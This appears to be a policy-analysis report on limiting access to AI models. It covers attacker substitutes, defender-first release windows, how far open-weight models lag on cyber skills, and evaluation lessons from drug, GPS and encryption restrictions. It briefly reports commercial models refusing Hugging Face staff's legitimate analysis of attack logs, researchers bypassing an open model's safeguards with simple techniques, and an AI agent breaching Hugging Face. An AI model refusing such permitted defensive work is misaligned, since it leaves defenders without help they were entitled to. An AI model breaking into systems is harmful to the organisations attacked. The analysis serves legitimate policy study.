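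## Allowing for substitutes and for head starts to defenders

When a regulator limits access to an AI model, attackers may use a substitute. They can switch to a rival's model, steal the restricted one or build something similar, much as some people who lose access to prescription painkillers turn to heroin. A restriction prevents harm only from people who have no substitute, and only until they find one.

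### What substitutes do to the running example

The screening rule in the running example stops 80 of the 100 dangerous users. If 60% of those 80 find an equally good substitute, the rule effectively stops only 32 people, so d falls from 80% to 32%. When h is $20 million, welfare under the rule falls from $580.1 million to minus $379.4 million. Welfare is still higher than under open access, because the rule prevents about $640 million of net harm and costs safe users only $20 million.

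| Blocked dangerous users who find a substitute | h = $20 million | h = $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 580.1 | 940.1 |
| 60% | −379.4 | 844.6 |
| 90% | −859.2 | 796.8 |
| All | −1,019.1 | 780.9 |
| Open access, for comparison | −999.1 | 800.9 |

The rule stops being worthwhile when 98.7% of the people it blocks find a substitute, or 87.4% if h is $2 million. These limits are high because the rule excludes few safe users and costs nothing to run. If running the rule cost $100 million a year, the limits would fall to 92.5% and 24.6%.

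If 60% of all the dangerous users found a substitute under a ban, and no safe user did, the ban would yield minus $1,199.4 million, compared with minus $379.4 million for the rule. The earlier figure of zero for a ban assumed that nobody gets round it.

Welfare also depends on which attackers find substitutes. In the earlier case of 90 amateurs and 10 far more harmful professionals, a rule that blocks 80% of each group blocks 80 people. If only the professionals find substitutes, 8 of those 80 get around the rule, but it loses 91% of its benefit and welfare falls to minus $875.8 million.

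Restricting access has some benefit even if every blocked attacker eventually finds a substitute, because finding one takes time. If attacks are spread evenly over a year, delaying all the blocked attackers by about five days prevents enough harm to make up for a year of wrongful exclusions. If h is $2 million, the delay needed is about 46 days.

When the substitute is a rival's model, the rival's policy matters as much as the developer's own. If the 60% in the first example all switch to one rival, persuading that rival to adopt the same rule is worth about $960 million a year.

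Safe users lose less from a restriction if they can also find substitutes. If wrongly refused people found them at the same rate as attackers, the rule's benefits and the losses to safe users would shrink in proportion, so a worthwhile rule that costs nothing to run would stay worthwhile at any rate below 100%. A restriction does worst when attackers find substitutes easily and safe users do not.

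### Attackers and defenders who substitute at different speeds

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey studies that problem for a developer that has finished an AI model and must decide how to release it. The developer can choose among four policies:

- controlled access, in which it hosts the model or decides who may use it
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the developer publishes the weights
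- immediate release of the weights with default safeguards
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions

Sophisticated attackers look for a substitute when the developer restricts access, and they can strip the safeguards from published weights. Opportunistic attackers rarely do either, but more of them appear when access is easy. Defenders, who include many independent software maintainers and organisations, may also look for substitutes.

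Commey gives each group an acquisition rate, which works like a chance of finding a substitute that stays constant over time. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. Rates for separate routes to a substitute add up, so a rate of 0.25 for theft and 0.70 for rival models would give a total of 0.95.

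The next step is to add up how long each group has access under controlled access, counting later access for less. If λ is a group's acquisition rate and ρ is the discount rate, the total is:

λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

With a discount rate of 0.35, access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. The formula gives attackers 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90. Anyone who had the model from the start would have 2.86, so control reduces access by 0.77 discounted years for attackers and 0.95 for defenders. Whenever attackers gain access at a higher rate than defenders, control leaves them with more discounted years of access.

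A policymaker may care more about a particular date. After one year of control, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so release would give access to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. In the baseline, each attacker gains slightly more capability from the model than each defender does, but release still adds more to the defenders as a group.

This is not yet a case for release. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes for the model, so release gives them nearly its full benefit. Defenders also have to turn access into working protection, and the extra capability may help attackers do more harm than it helps defenders prevent.

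### When release does better than control

In a simplified version of the model, where each unit of capability always does the same amount of harm or good, Commey derives the acquisition rate above which release is better than control. As an invented example, suppose that sophisticated attackers would do $100 million of harm if they had the model from the start, and that release brings other benefits worth $40 million after subtracting the harm from opportunistic misuse and the cost of being unable to recall the weights.

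If attackers could never find a substitute, control would be better than release by $60 million. Let θ be this advantage as a share of the attackers' harm, here 0.6. The threshold is:

ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

This comes to 0.525 a year, or an average wait of 1.9 years. If attackers take longer than that on average, control is better. At the baseline rate of 0.95 a year, control prevents only about $27 million of harm from attackers and gives up $40 million of other benefits, so release is better.

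In some cases no threshold exists. If the other effects of release are harmful on balance, perhaps because release attracts many amateurs, control is better no matter how quickly the sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If the other benefits exceed $100 million, release is better even if those attackers never find a substitute.

### How much the ranking depends on the inputs

In the full model, a large lead for attackers is disproportionately harmful. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years has the highest welfare score, −1.067. Open weights with safeguards come close at −1.112, while controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights score −1.955. Commey set the maximum window at two years and warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is so close to that limit.

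The baseline values are illustrative assumptions, so Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, because the combinations may not be equally likely.

These results also change a great deal with the range allowed for each input. Commey found controlled access best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. Open weights with safeguards was still best most often with the wider ranges, but by only about one percentage point. Many of the cases where the window was best were also near ties.

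The table shows how often controlled access was best when one input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its original range:

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Attackers' acquisition rate, relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Rare large losses under controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |

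The large losses in the last row could come from a break-in at the developer, for example. Substitution affects the result, but less than the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access do. Someone who argues for open release only because foreign spies will get the model anyway leaves out the inputs with the largest effects.

The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which fits open-weight substitutes poorly. When a rival publishes its weights, both groups can download them on the same day. Attackers can still be ahead if they are better at theft or quicker to put the new model to use, but their lead may be smaller than one calculated from separate acquisition rates. Commey acknowledges that the model rules out such shared events.

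### Whether defenders can finish in time

A defender-first window helps only if the selected defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if the window never ends. The other factor reduces that chance to allow for the deadline. At the baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, defenders need 4.8 months on average, which gives these results:

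| Length of window | Chance that defenders deploy first |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% |
| 3 months | 42% |
| 6 months | 60% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| No limit | 72% |

Extending the window from six months to a year raises the chance of success by only ten percentage points. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window has an 11% chance of success, and even an unlimited one would not raise that chance. In that case, paying for engineers who can test and install fixes would help more than lengthening the window.

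The formula treats protection as one event, but thousands of organisations would have to protect themselves separately. In the baseline, selected defenders also have less than half the reach of defenders under open release, because the people who maintain obscure software may not be selected. A developer could improve the result by choosing recipients who maintain software that many others use.

### A race to fix flaws or exploit them

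*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the defender-first window. It models a race between one defender and one attacker over up to three software flaws. In each week-long round, each side can attempt one step on one flaw.

The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users install the patch gradually over nine weeks, a period based on industry data. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, which can then do damage every week until all users have the patch. Once the patch ships, the attacker can instead find the flaw by studying the patch.

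A better AI model raises the chance that each step succeeds in a given week. The developer can release the new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender early, or withhold it from both. Withholding it leaves both sides with the previous model, so the defender gains no lead.

When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely rises, from −13.79 to −13.22. (One unit is a week's damage from one unpatched flaw, and welfare also falls slightly with each action the defender takes.) Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place.

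If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare improves from −13.22 to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26. The defender's protection therefore comes from having a better model than the attacker, since a better model that both sides share does little.

The weekly success rates in the paper help to explain this. If a step has a 25% chance of success each week, it takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these averages:

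| Weeks needed with | GPT-4o | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker: find the flaw and build an exploit | 39 | 12 | 7 |
| Defender: find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch | 35 | 13 | 10 |

If the attacker and the defender both have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the patch ships first on average.

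Landolt and colleagues attribute the Red Queen's race to the defender's longer list of steps, but at GPT-4o's rates the defender is still slightly faster. The attacker overtakes the defender largely because the estimated weekly chance of building an exploit rises more than sixfold between the two models, while the chance of completing a patch test rises about threefold. If future models improve patching more than exploitation, equal access could favour the defender. Faster installation would also help, since a patch protects users only once they install it.

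### Where the 168 days come from

The −9.47 appears to be calculated with the attacker one model behind for all 48 weeks of the race. A shorter window provides most of the same benefit. In the main case, the best window lasts 24 weeks and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48, which is 93% of the gain from the permanent gap. The developer loses 0.05 for each further week of delay, so keeping the model from attackers for the other 24 weeks would lose the developer 1.2 and add less than 0.3 to the defender's welfare.

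The length of the window depends on choices with little evidence behind them. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one that made the decision nontrivial. They also assumed two flaws to get 168 days; with one flaw, the best window is 84 days. They present the result as support for the strategy, not as a precise duration.

The success rates are even weaker, because they come from five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by the language model GPT-5.1. All five read the same benchmark results and estimated how likely each step was to succeed within a week. For Mythos Preview, the panel estimated a 26% chance of building an exploit, plus or minus 8 percentage points.

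Landolt and colleagues tested the effect of this spread by drawing new rates from it 150 times for each of four successive model releases. An early release to defenders was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. But the spread probably understates the real uncertainty, because five versions of one model given the same evidence are likely to make the same mistakes. Human experts badly overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory trial, and nobody has run a similar check on these estimates. Measuring how long real teams take to find and patch flaws with each model would be far more informative.

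### Why the two models disagree

Both models favour a defender-first window in their main case, but one window is almost four times as long as the other. They make very different assumptions:

| | Commey | Landolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers during the window | May find a substitute at any time | Keep the previous model until the window ends |
| Defenders | Selected ones get the model first | One defender represents everyone |
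| Amateur attackers | More appear after an open release | Left out |
| Protection | Arrives all at once | Takes several steps, then spreads among users |
| Loss from weights that nobody can recall | Included | Left out |
| Source of the main inputs | Illustrative values | Estimates by a language model |

The most important difference is whether attackers can find a substitute while they wait. At Commey's baseline rate, there is a 35% chance that they would do so within 168 days, which would end the defenders' head start earlier than the developer planned. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers for future work, so their estimate of the head start's benefit is probably too high when the developer has close rivals.

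Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the attacker has no costs and cares only about doing damage, so real attackers would probably attack less than this one. Commey ignores substitutes that other defenders find during the window, which makes the window look less useful than it is.

Landolt and colleagues warn that a developer may cut the window short because delay costs it money. Commey points out that restricting access can protect subscription revenue even if it does nothing for security, so a developer may instead restrict access for too long. Which is more likely depends on whether the developer can charge for access during the window.

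### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to track. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures their lag behind closed models by finding the closed model that performs most like a new open one and comparing their release dates. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

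The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity. But across all subjects, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

Estimates of general ability give shorter lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out in November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

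A short general lag can hide a large gap in dangerous skills. By Raschka's measure, the earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its launch in July. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 produced the most serious kind of exploit in none of 41 browser tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20. Kimi K3 did complete "The Last Ones", the small network that Mythos Preview was the first to break into, in April, but in only one of ten attempts.

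Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that it can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their finding does not show that the two models are equally capable. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so those would be the models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

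Even so, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came near the end of a 168-day window. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*), and CAISI published the assessment 163 days later, on 17 September. A developer planning a window of that length now should expect a serious open-weight competitor before it ends.

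Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would also give defenders a head start by letting selected security partners use GLM-5.3 first and holding back the weights for two weeks. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders would have only a 9% chance of deploying protection in that time. Default safeguards added little protection after release, since Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

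### What a lag of a few months is worth

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, still could not produce the most serious exploits in July 2026. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing that June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had come close enough to the best closed ones to settle the question of restricting Mythos.

In the running example, a four-month delay for every blocked attacker prevents a third of the harm the screening rule would otherwise prevent in a year. This benefit is worth about $530 million, or $53 million if h is $2 million, compared with at most $20 million in losses to safe users. The rule would be worth having in both cases if it cost little to run. Uren's argument becomes stronger once an equivalent model is available, because the restriction then stops only people who cannot use the substitute. Regulators should therefore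 review a restriction whenever a comparable model comes out, not just on a fixed date.

The lag between release dates is only a rough guide to how long a particular attacker has to wait. A group that steals the original model may wait less, while one that depends on open weights may wait longer because large models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. But renting access to an open model can be very cheap. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made less progress.

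Defenders benefit from open models too. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the records private. A restriction that delayed open models would have left them with a less useful substitute.

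People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The evidence on patches supports him. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Defenders who use a head start to find thousands of flaws may therefore help attackers if they publish the fixes long before users can install them.

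### Measuring risk against what is already available

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that analysts should measure the risk of an open model against its substitutes. The definition of h as added harm already does this.

The rule works properly only if analysts treat benefits in the same way. Suppose ten open models, released over several years, each raise a dangerous user's chance of success by one percentage point. If a successful attack does $200 million of damage, each release adds $2 million of expected harm per dangerous user, or about $200 million across all 100. Every release looks worthwhile if analysts compare this harm with the full $1,000 that each safe user gains from AI.

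But safe users already have the previous model as well. If each release adds only $100 to each safe user's gain, the added benefit is about $100 million, and each of the ten releases does more harm than good. Analysts who compare the added harm with the total benefit would approve all ten and end up with the $20 million case, where open access loses about $1 billion a year.

The rule can also become circular when developers count substitutes that do not exist yet. Two developers might each decide that publishing adds no risk because the other is about to publish anyway, and both would then release models they would otherwise have withheld. A substitute that attackers can use today should count fully in lowering the estimate of added harm. One that a rival may publish in six months should lower the estimate only for the period after its release, and only in proportion to the chance that the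 rival goes ahead.

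## Checking afterwards whether a restriction worked

Once a restriction is in force, people can compare the forecasts behind it with what happens, but they cannot observe what would have happened without the restriction. Suppose a country introduces a licence and successful attacks fall from 100 a year to 60. If attacks fell from 100 to 80 in similar countries without a licence, the licence probably prevented about 20 attacks a year, not 40.

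A good evaluation needs a comparison group or period. It should measure harm, because counts of refusals or arrests measure only officials' activity. It also has to check whether harm has moved elsewhere and count what safe users lost. Drug restrictions are useful cases because hospitals, employers and coroners regularly record some of the harm.

### A shortage that lasted a few months

Pseudoephedrine and ephedrine clear a blocked nose, but they are key ingredients of methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant. Only large factories can make them, so a government may be able to control the supply.

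In mid-1995, a US government operation cut off much of that supply. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, drug treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Suppose hospital admissions were initially down 50% and this reduction shrank steadily to zero over those 18 months. The average reduction would be 47% in an evaluation covering only the first two months, but 7.5% in one covering five years.

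The choice of outcome also matters because the welfare test is mainly about harm to others. Much of the harm behind a hospital admission falls on the person who took the drug, while burglary and assault harm other people. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even while the drug was scarce.

Blemings and Cunningham (2024) reviewed this and later research in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*. They concluded that controls on the ingredients were probably cost-effective at first, but that illegal producers later adjusted. If a rule keeps burdening honest buyers after its benefit has faded, it can end up reducing welfare.

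### Fewer laboratories, but as much methamphetamine

Some producers adjusted by extracting the ingredients from cold tablets sold in shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted those sales. Most limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Shops had to keep the tablets out of customers' reach, and many also had to check identification and record each sale in a logbook.

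WRVO (2007), a public radio station, reported early figures showing that police seizures of methamphetamine laboratories had fallen by 55% in Missouri, 73% in Iowa and Kansas, and 88% in Nebraska.

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the different start dates of the state laws. They used states that had no law yet to estimate what would have happened without one. If discoveries fell from 14 a month to 7 in a state with a new law, and from 14 to 12 in states without one, the law would account for five of the seven fewer discoveries. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, so the researchers also checked that the groups' trends were not diverging in the year before the laws.

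They estimated that the laws reduced discoveries by about 5 a month in each state, from an average of 13.9, or 36%. The total number of discoveries fell by more than half between 2004 and 2007, but the decline had started before most of the laws, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have given the laws too much credit. (The states in WRVO's report may also have had larger effects than average, because they had many small laboratories.)

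The 36% fall counts only laboratories that police found, and the laws may have changed the share they found. Some police forces used the new logbooks to visit people who bought tablets repeatedly. If a law halves the number of laboratories but makes each remaining one 10% more likely to be found, discoveries fall by only 45%. The true effect may therefore have been a little larger than the estimate. In other cases the estimate could be too large. If a rule pushed producers into better hiding places, discoveries would fall even if production did not.

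Dobkin and colleagues therefore also used measures that the logbooks could not affect. They found no significant change in the price of methamphetamine, and if anything its purity rose slightly. The share of workers who failed drug tests did not change either, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 10%. Hospital drug tests and arrests also showed no clear change, though those estimates were less precise.

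The likely explanation is that producers elsewhere replaced the lost supply. The US Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that small domestic laboratories supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. From 2004 to 2006, seizures of the drug at the south-western border rose by 19%, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%.

Whether the laws worked depends on the harm they were meant to prevent. Home laboratories leave toxic waste and can catch fire, so having fewer of them benefits the neighbours. If the aim was to reduce addiction, there is no sign that the laws succeeded.

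The benefit to neighbours also has to exceed the loss to people with colds. If the average effect held in every state, police found about 3,100 fewer laboratories a year. Suppose 20 million people bought the tablets and each lost $5 worth of time, or $100 million in all. That is about $32,000 for each of those 3,100 laboratories, so the laws would be worthwhile only if a laboratory did more damage than that. The figure for buyers' losses is invented, and Dobkin and colleagues noted that nobody had yet fully measured the real one.

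The fall in the number of laboratories did not last either. *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (Pharmaceutical Commerce, 2013) reported that the US Government Accountability Office had found laboratory incidents rising again. One cause was "smurfing", in which several people each buy a legal amount and then pool their tablets. Shops' records would show all of these buyers obeying the limit, so compliance was a poor measure of whether the restriction worked.

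Comparison groups can also be exposed to the restriction. Several large chains, including Walmart and CVS, planned to apply the restrictions nationwide around August 2005, before many states required them to. States without a law would then have seen some of the same effects, making the laws look less effective than they were. Dobkin and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the 22 states that had acted before that date and got similar results.

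### From OxyContin to heroin

OxyContin is a painkiller that releases an opioid, oxycodone, over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version much harder to crush. Patients could still swallow the pill as before, so the change restricted a dangerous use while taking almost nothing away from safe users (in the test's notation, f was close to zero).

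The new OxyContin pill was introduced in every state at once in 2010, so there was no state without it to use as a comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. The share of people who misused it each year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill mattered, outcomes should have changed most in states with high rates of misuse, like Rhode Island.

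OxyContin misuse fell by nearly half in the states where it had been most common and rose slightly where it had been rarest. Heroin deaths had been almost unrelated to OxyContin misuse before 2010, but afterwards they rose fastest in the high-misuse states. Each percentage-point fall in misuse caused by the new pill was accompanied by 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues calculated that the new pill could explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in US heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This national figure is less certain than the difference between states, because it assumes that the new pill would have had no effect in a state with no misuse.

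Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin on 5 August 2010 and began shipping only the reformulated pill on 9 August. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tried every month from 2009 to 2011 as the possible date of a change in trend, and September 2010 was the best fit for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downturn at that time, which makes a general crackdown on painkillers an unlikely cause.

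Other researchers had objected that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues agreed that deaths had risen slightly from 2007, but replied that this could not explain such a sharp change in 2010.

Neither team found that the new pill reduced total deaths in the first few years. Evans and colleagues divided the states into four groups, by whether their oxycodone supply and their rate of heroin deaths had been high or low before the change. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly afterwards in every group except the one where both had been high. The restriction may therefore have saved lives only where heroin was hard to find.

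The results worsened over time. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison to 2017. They estimated that a state whose misuse rate had been 0.23 percentage points higher before the reformulation had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017. Most of the increase involved fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that dealers had begun to mix into heroin and cocaine. They argue that the new pill sent customers to illegal dealers, and that the larger illegal market then attracted cheaper and deadlier products.

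They had also looked for a benefit that might take years to appear. If fewer people started misusing OxyContin, fewer should later become dependent on opioids. They found no sign of this benefit, because first-time admissions for heroin treatment rose in the states most affected by the change.

A longer study also leaves more time for unrelated events to affect the comparison. Fentanyl might have reached some high-misuse states early for reasons unrelated to OxyContin. Powell and Pacula allowed for earlier misuse of other painkillers and for differences in population, and their main results held, but these checks can't rule out every other cause. I therefore trust the finding of an early shift to heroin more than the exact number of extra deaths in 2017.

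### Switching off the degraded GPS signal

The US military built the satellite navigation system GPS and let civilians use it for free, but deliberately made the public signal less accurate so that enemy forces could not aim with it as well as American forces could. This policy, called Selective Availability, made GPS less useful to every civilian to deny accuracy to a few dangerous users.

The government switched this feature off at midnight on 1 May 2000. Route Fifty's *President orders elimination of 'fudge factor' in satellite positioning system* (2000) reported that equipment that had been accurate to within 100 yards became accurate to within 20. A rescue crew looking for a boat would need to search only one twenty-fifth of the area. Clinton (2000) promised civilians up to ten times the previous accuracy in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*.

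That gain was easy to measure because the change was sudden and anyone with a receiver could check it. The harm was much harder to measure. The government couldn't compare enemy missile attacks with and without the better signal, so it relied on forecasts. According to the White House's *Statement by the President Regarding the United States' Decision to Stop Degrading*, threat assessments had concluded that ending the policy would have "minimal impact on national security". The United States had also shown that it could block GPS in a single region when it needed to. This was a much narrower restriction than a worse signal for the whole world, because it would affect civilians only near a conflict.

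Safe users had also found a substitute. During the 1990s, the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that removed most of the deliberate error for ships near the coast, so one part of the government was paying to undo what another part was doing. An enemy with a fixed receiver at a known location could calculate similar corrections.

Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected theories that the decision was meant to undercut a European rival or to help Al Gore's presidential campaign. Suspicion of such motives is a reason to publish the evidence behind a decision, even though the motives would not show that the decision was wrong. The president's statement gave the conclusion of the threat assessments but no figures that outsiders could check.

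Switching the feature off did not remove all of its drawbacks, since the government could have switched it on again. According to the official page *Selective Availability*, civilian users remained concerned about this until September 2007, when the government decided to buy new satellites without the feature. A company deciding whether to build a product around GPS would have to allow for that risk. Evaluators should check whether safe users expect a restriction to return, as well as whether it is in force.

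### Encryption, which people could copy

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It protects bank payments, but it also hides the messages of criminals and foreign governments from American intelligence agencies. For most of the 1990s, US companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, so a determined attacker can try them all. In 1995, a French researcher broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using idle time on ordinary office computers and a few larger machines.

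The export limits made American software less secure for honest customers abroad, while people who wanted strong encryption could get it elsewhere, because programmers in other countries wrote their own. The rules also treated printed books differently from software, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, an American encryption program, and rebuilt it for anyone to copy. In January 2000, the United States began allowing companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a government review.

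The number of strong encryption products that American companies exported would have been a poor measure of whether the export limits worked. The limits directly reduced that number, whether or not they kept strong encryption from dangerous people. A better measure would have been the share of their targets' messages that government agencies could read. Only the agencies could know that share, so outsiders could not fully evaluate the limits.

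The harm to safe users lasted long after the limits were relaxed, so an evaluation that ended in 2000 would have missed some of it. Many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys to support old software. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using these keys, in attacks known as FREAK and Logjam.

### What changes when copying is free

Encryption is the closest of these cases to an AI model with open weights. A methamphetamine producer needs more pseudoephedrine for every batch, so limits on sales can keep hindering production for years. Someone who has downloaded a model can use it repeatedly and share copies. A restriction on a hosted model may therefore lose its benefit almost at once when a rival publishes the weights of an equivalent model. An evaluator should compare misuse before and after each such release, because a yearly average could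 hide the change.

Price is also a less useful measure for AI models than for drugs. When methamphetamine became scarce in 1995, its price rose within months, but a model that is free to download has no price to track. Criminals do have to pay, however, for stolen accounts and for services that bypass a model's safeguards. If stricter user checks are working, the price of a stolen, approved account should rise, unless buyers have moved to another model.

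The shift from OxyContin to heroin has a closer parallel in AI. A developer that closes an attacker's account will record less misuse, even if the attacker switches to an open model and continues the attacks with no safeguards and no records for the police to trace. To detect this, an evaluator needs reports from victims that cover attacks made with any model.

State-by-state comparisons are harder to make for AI, because AI services cross borders easily and a developer usually changes its rules for everyone at once. A developer could instead introduce a new filter to different groups of customers on different dates and compare the groups. It could also compare applicants whose vetting scores were just high enough to pass with those who narrowly failed. These two groups should be very similar, so later differences in their work would show how much the refusal held it back. Where the possible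 harm is small, the developer could assign a strict or a lenient filter at random, though this would be reckless for questions about smallpox.

It is also hard to tell whether a rule worked when attacks are rare. Suppose only ten dangerous users want a model, and each has a 12% chance of a successful attack in a year with it and a 2% chance without it. A rule that keeps the model from eight of them lowers the expected number of successful attacks from 1.2 a year to 0.4, and raises the chance of a year without any from 28% to 66%. One year without a successful attack is therefore weak evidence that the rule works.

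### Records an AI developer would need

The developer can fairly easily estimate f, the share of safe users that a rule wrongly excludes. It can investigate a random sample of the people it refused, nearly all of whom will be safe, and use the result to estimate how many safe users the rule excluded.

The share of dangerous users that the rule stops, d, is much harder to estimate. In the running example, the screening rule admits 20 dangerous users among almost 980,000 people. A thorough check of 10,000 of them, chosen at random, would have an 81% chance of finding no dangerous users. The developer would do better to pay testers to pose as attackers. If 200 testers tried and the rule stopped 160, the estimate of d would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Real attackers may be more skilful or more patient than the testers, so the estimate could be too high.

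For a study comparable to those of cold medicine and OxyContin, a developer would need to keep:

- the date of every change to a model, filter or vetting rule, and which customers it affected
- each decision to approve or refuse, with the score, the threshold and the reason, including decisions from at least a year before the rule began
- applications that people started and abandoned, waiting times, appeals and their results
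- follow-up surveys of refused users, asking what they used instead and what work they gave up
- results from testers who posed as attackers, using the same tests before and after each change
- the number of staff looking for misuse and the tools they used, so that a change in detection is not mistaken for a change in misuse
- confirmed attacks reported by victims, banks, hospitals and police, with the model used if anyone knows it
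- the dates on which comparable models became available elsewhere

Some of this conflicts with users' privacy. For most purposes, a developer can keep a record of the decision and delete the conversation, or keep the full text of only a small random sample. Customers whose requests the developer never stores will be missing from parts of the study. If they are mostly hospitals and banks, the study will provide little evidence about some of the most valuable defenders.

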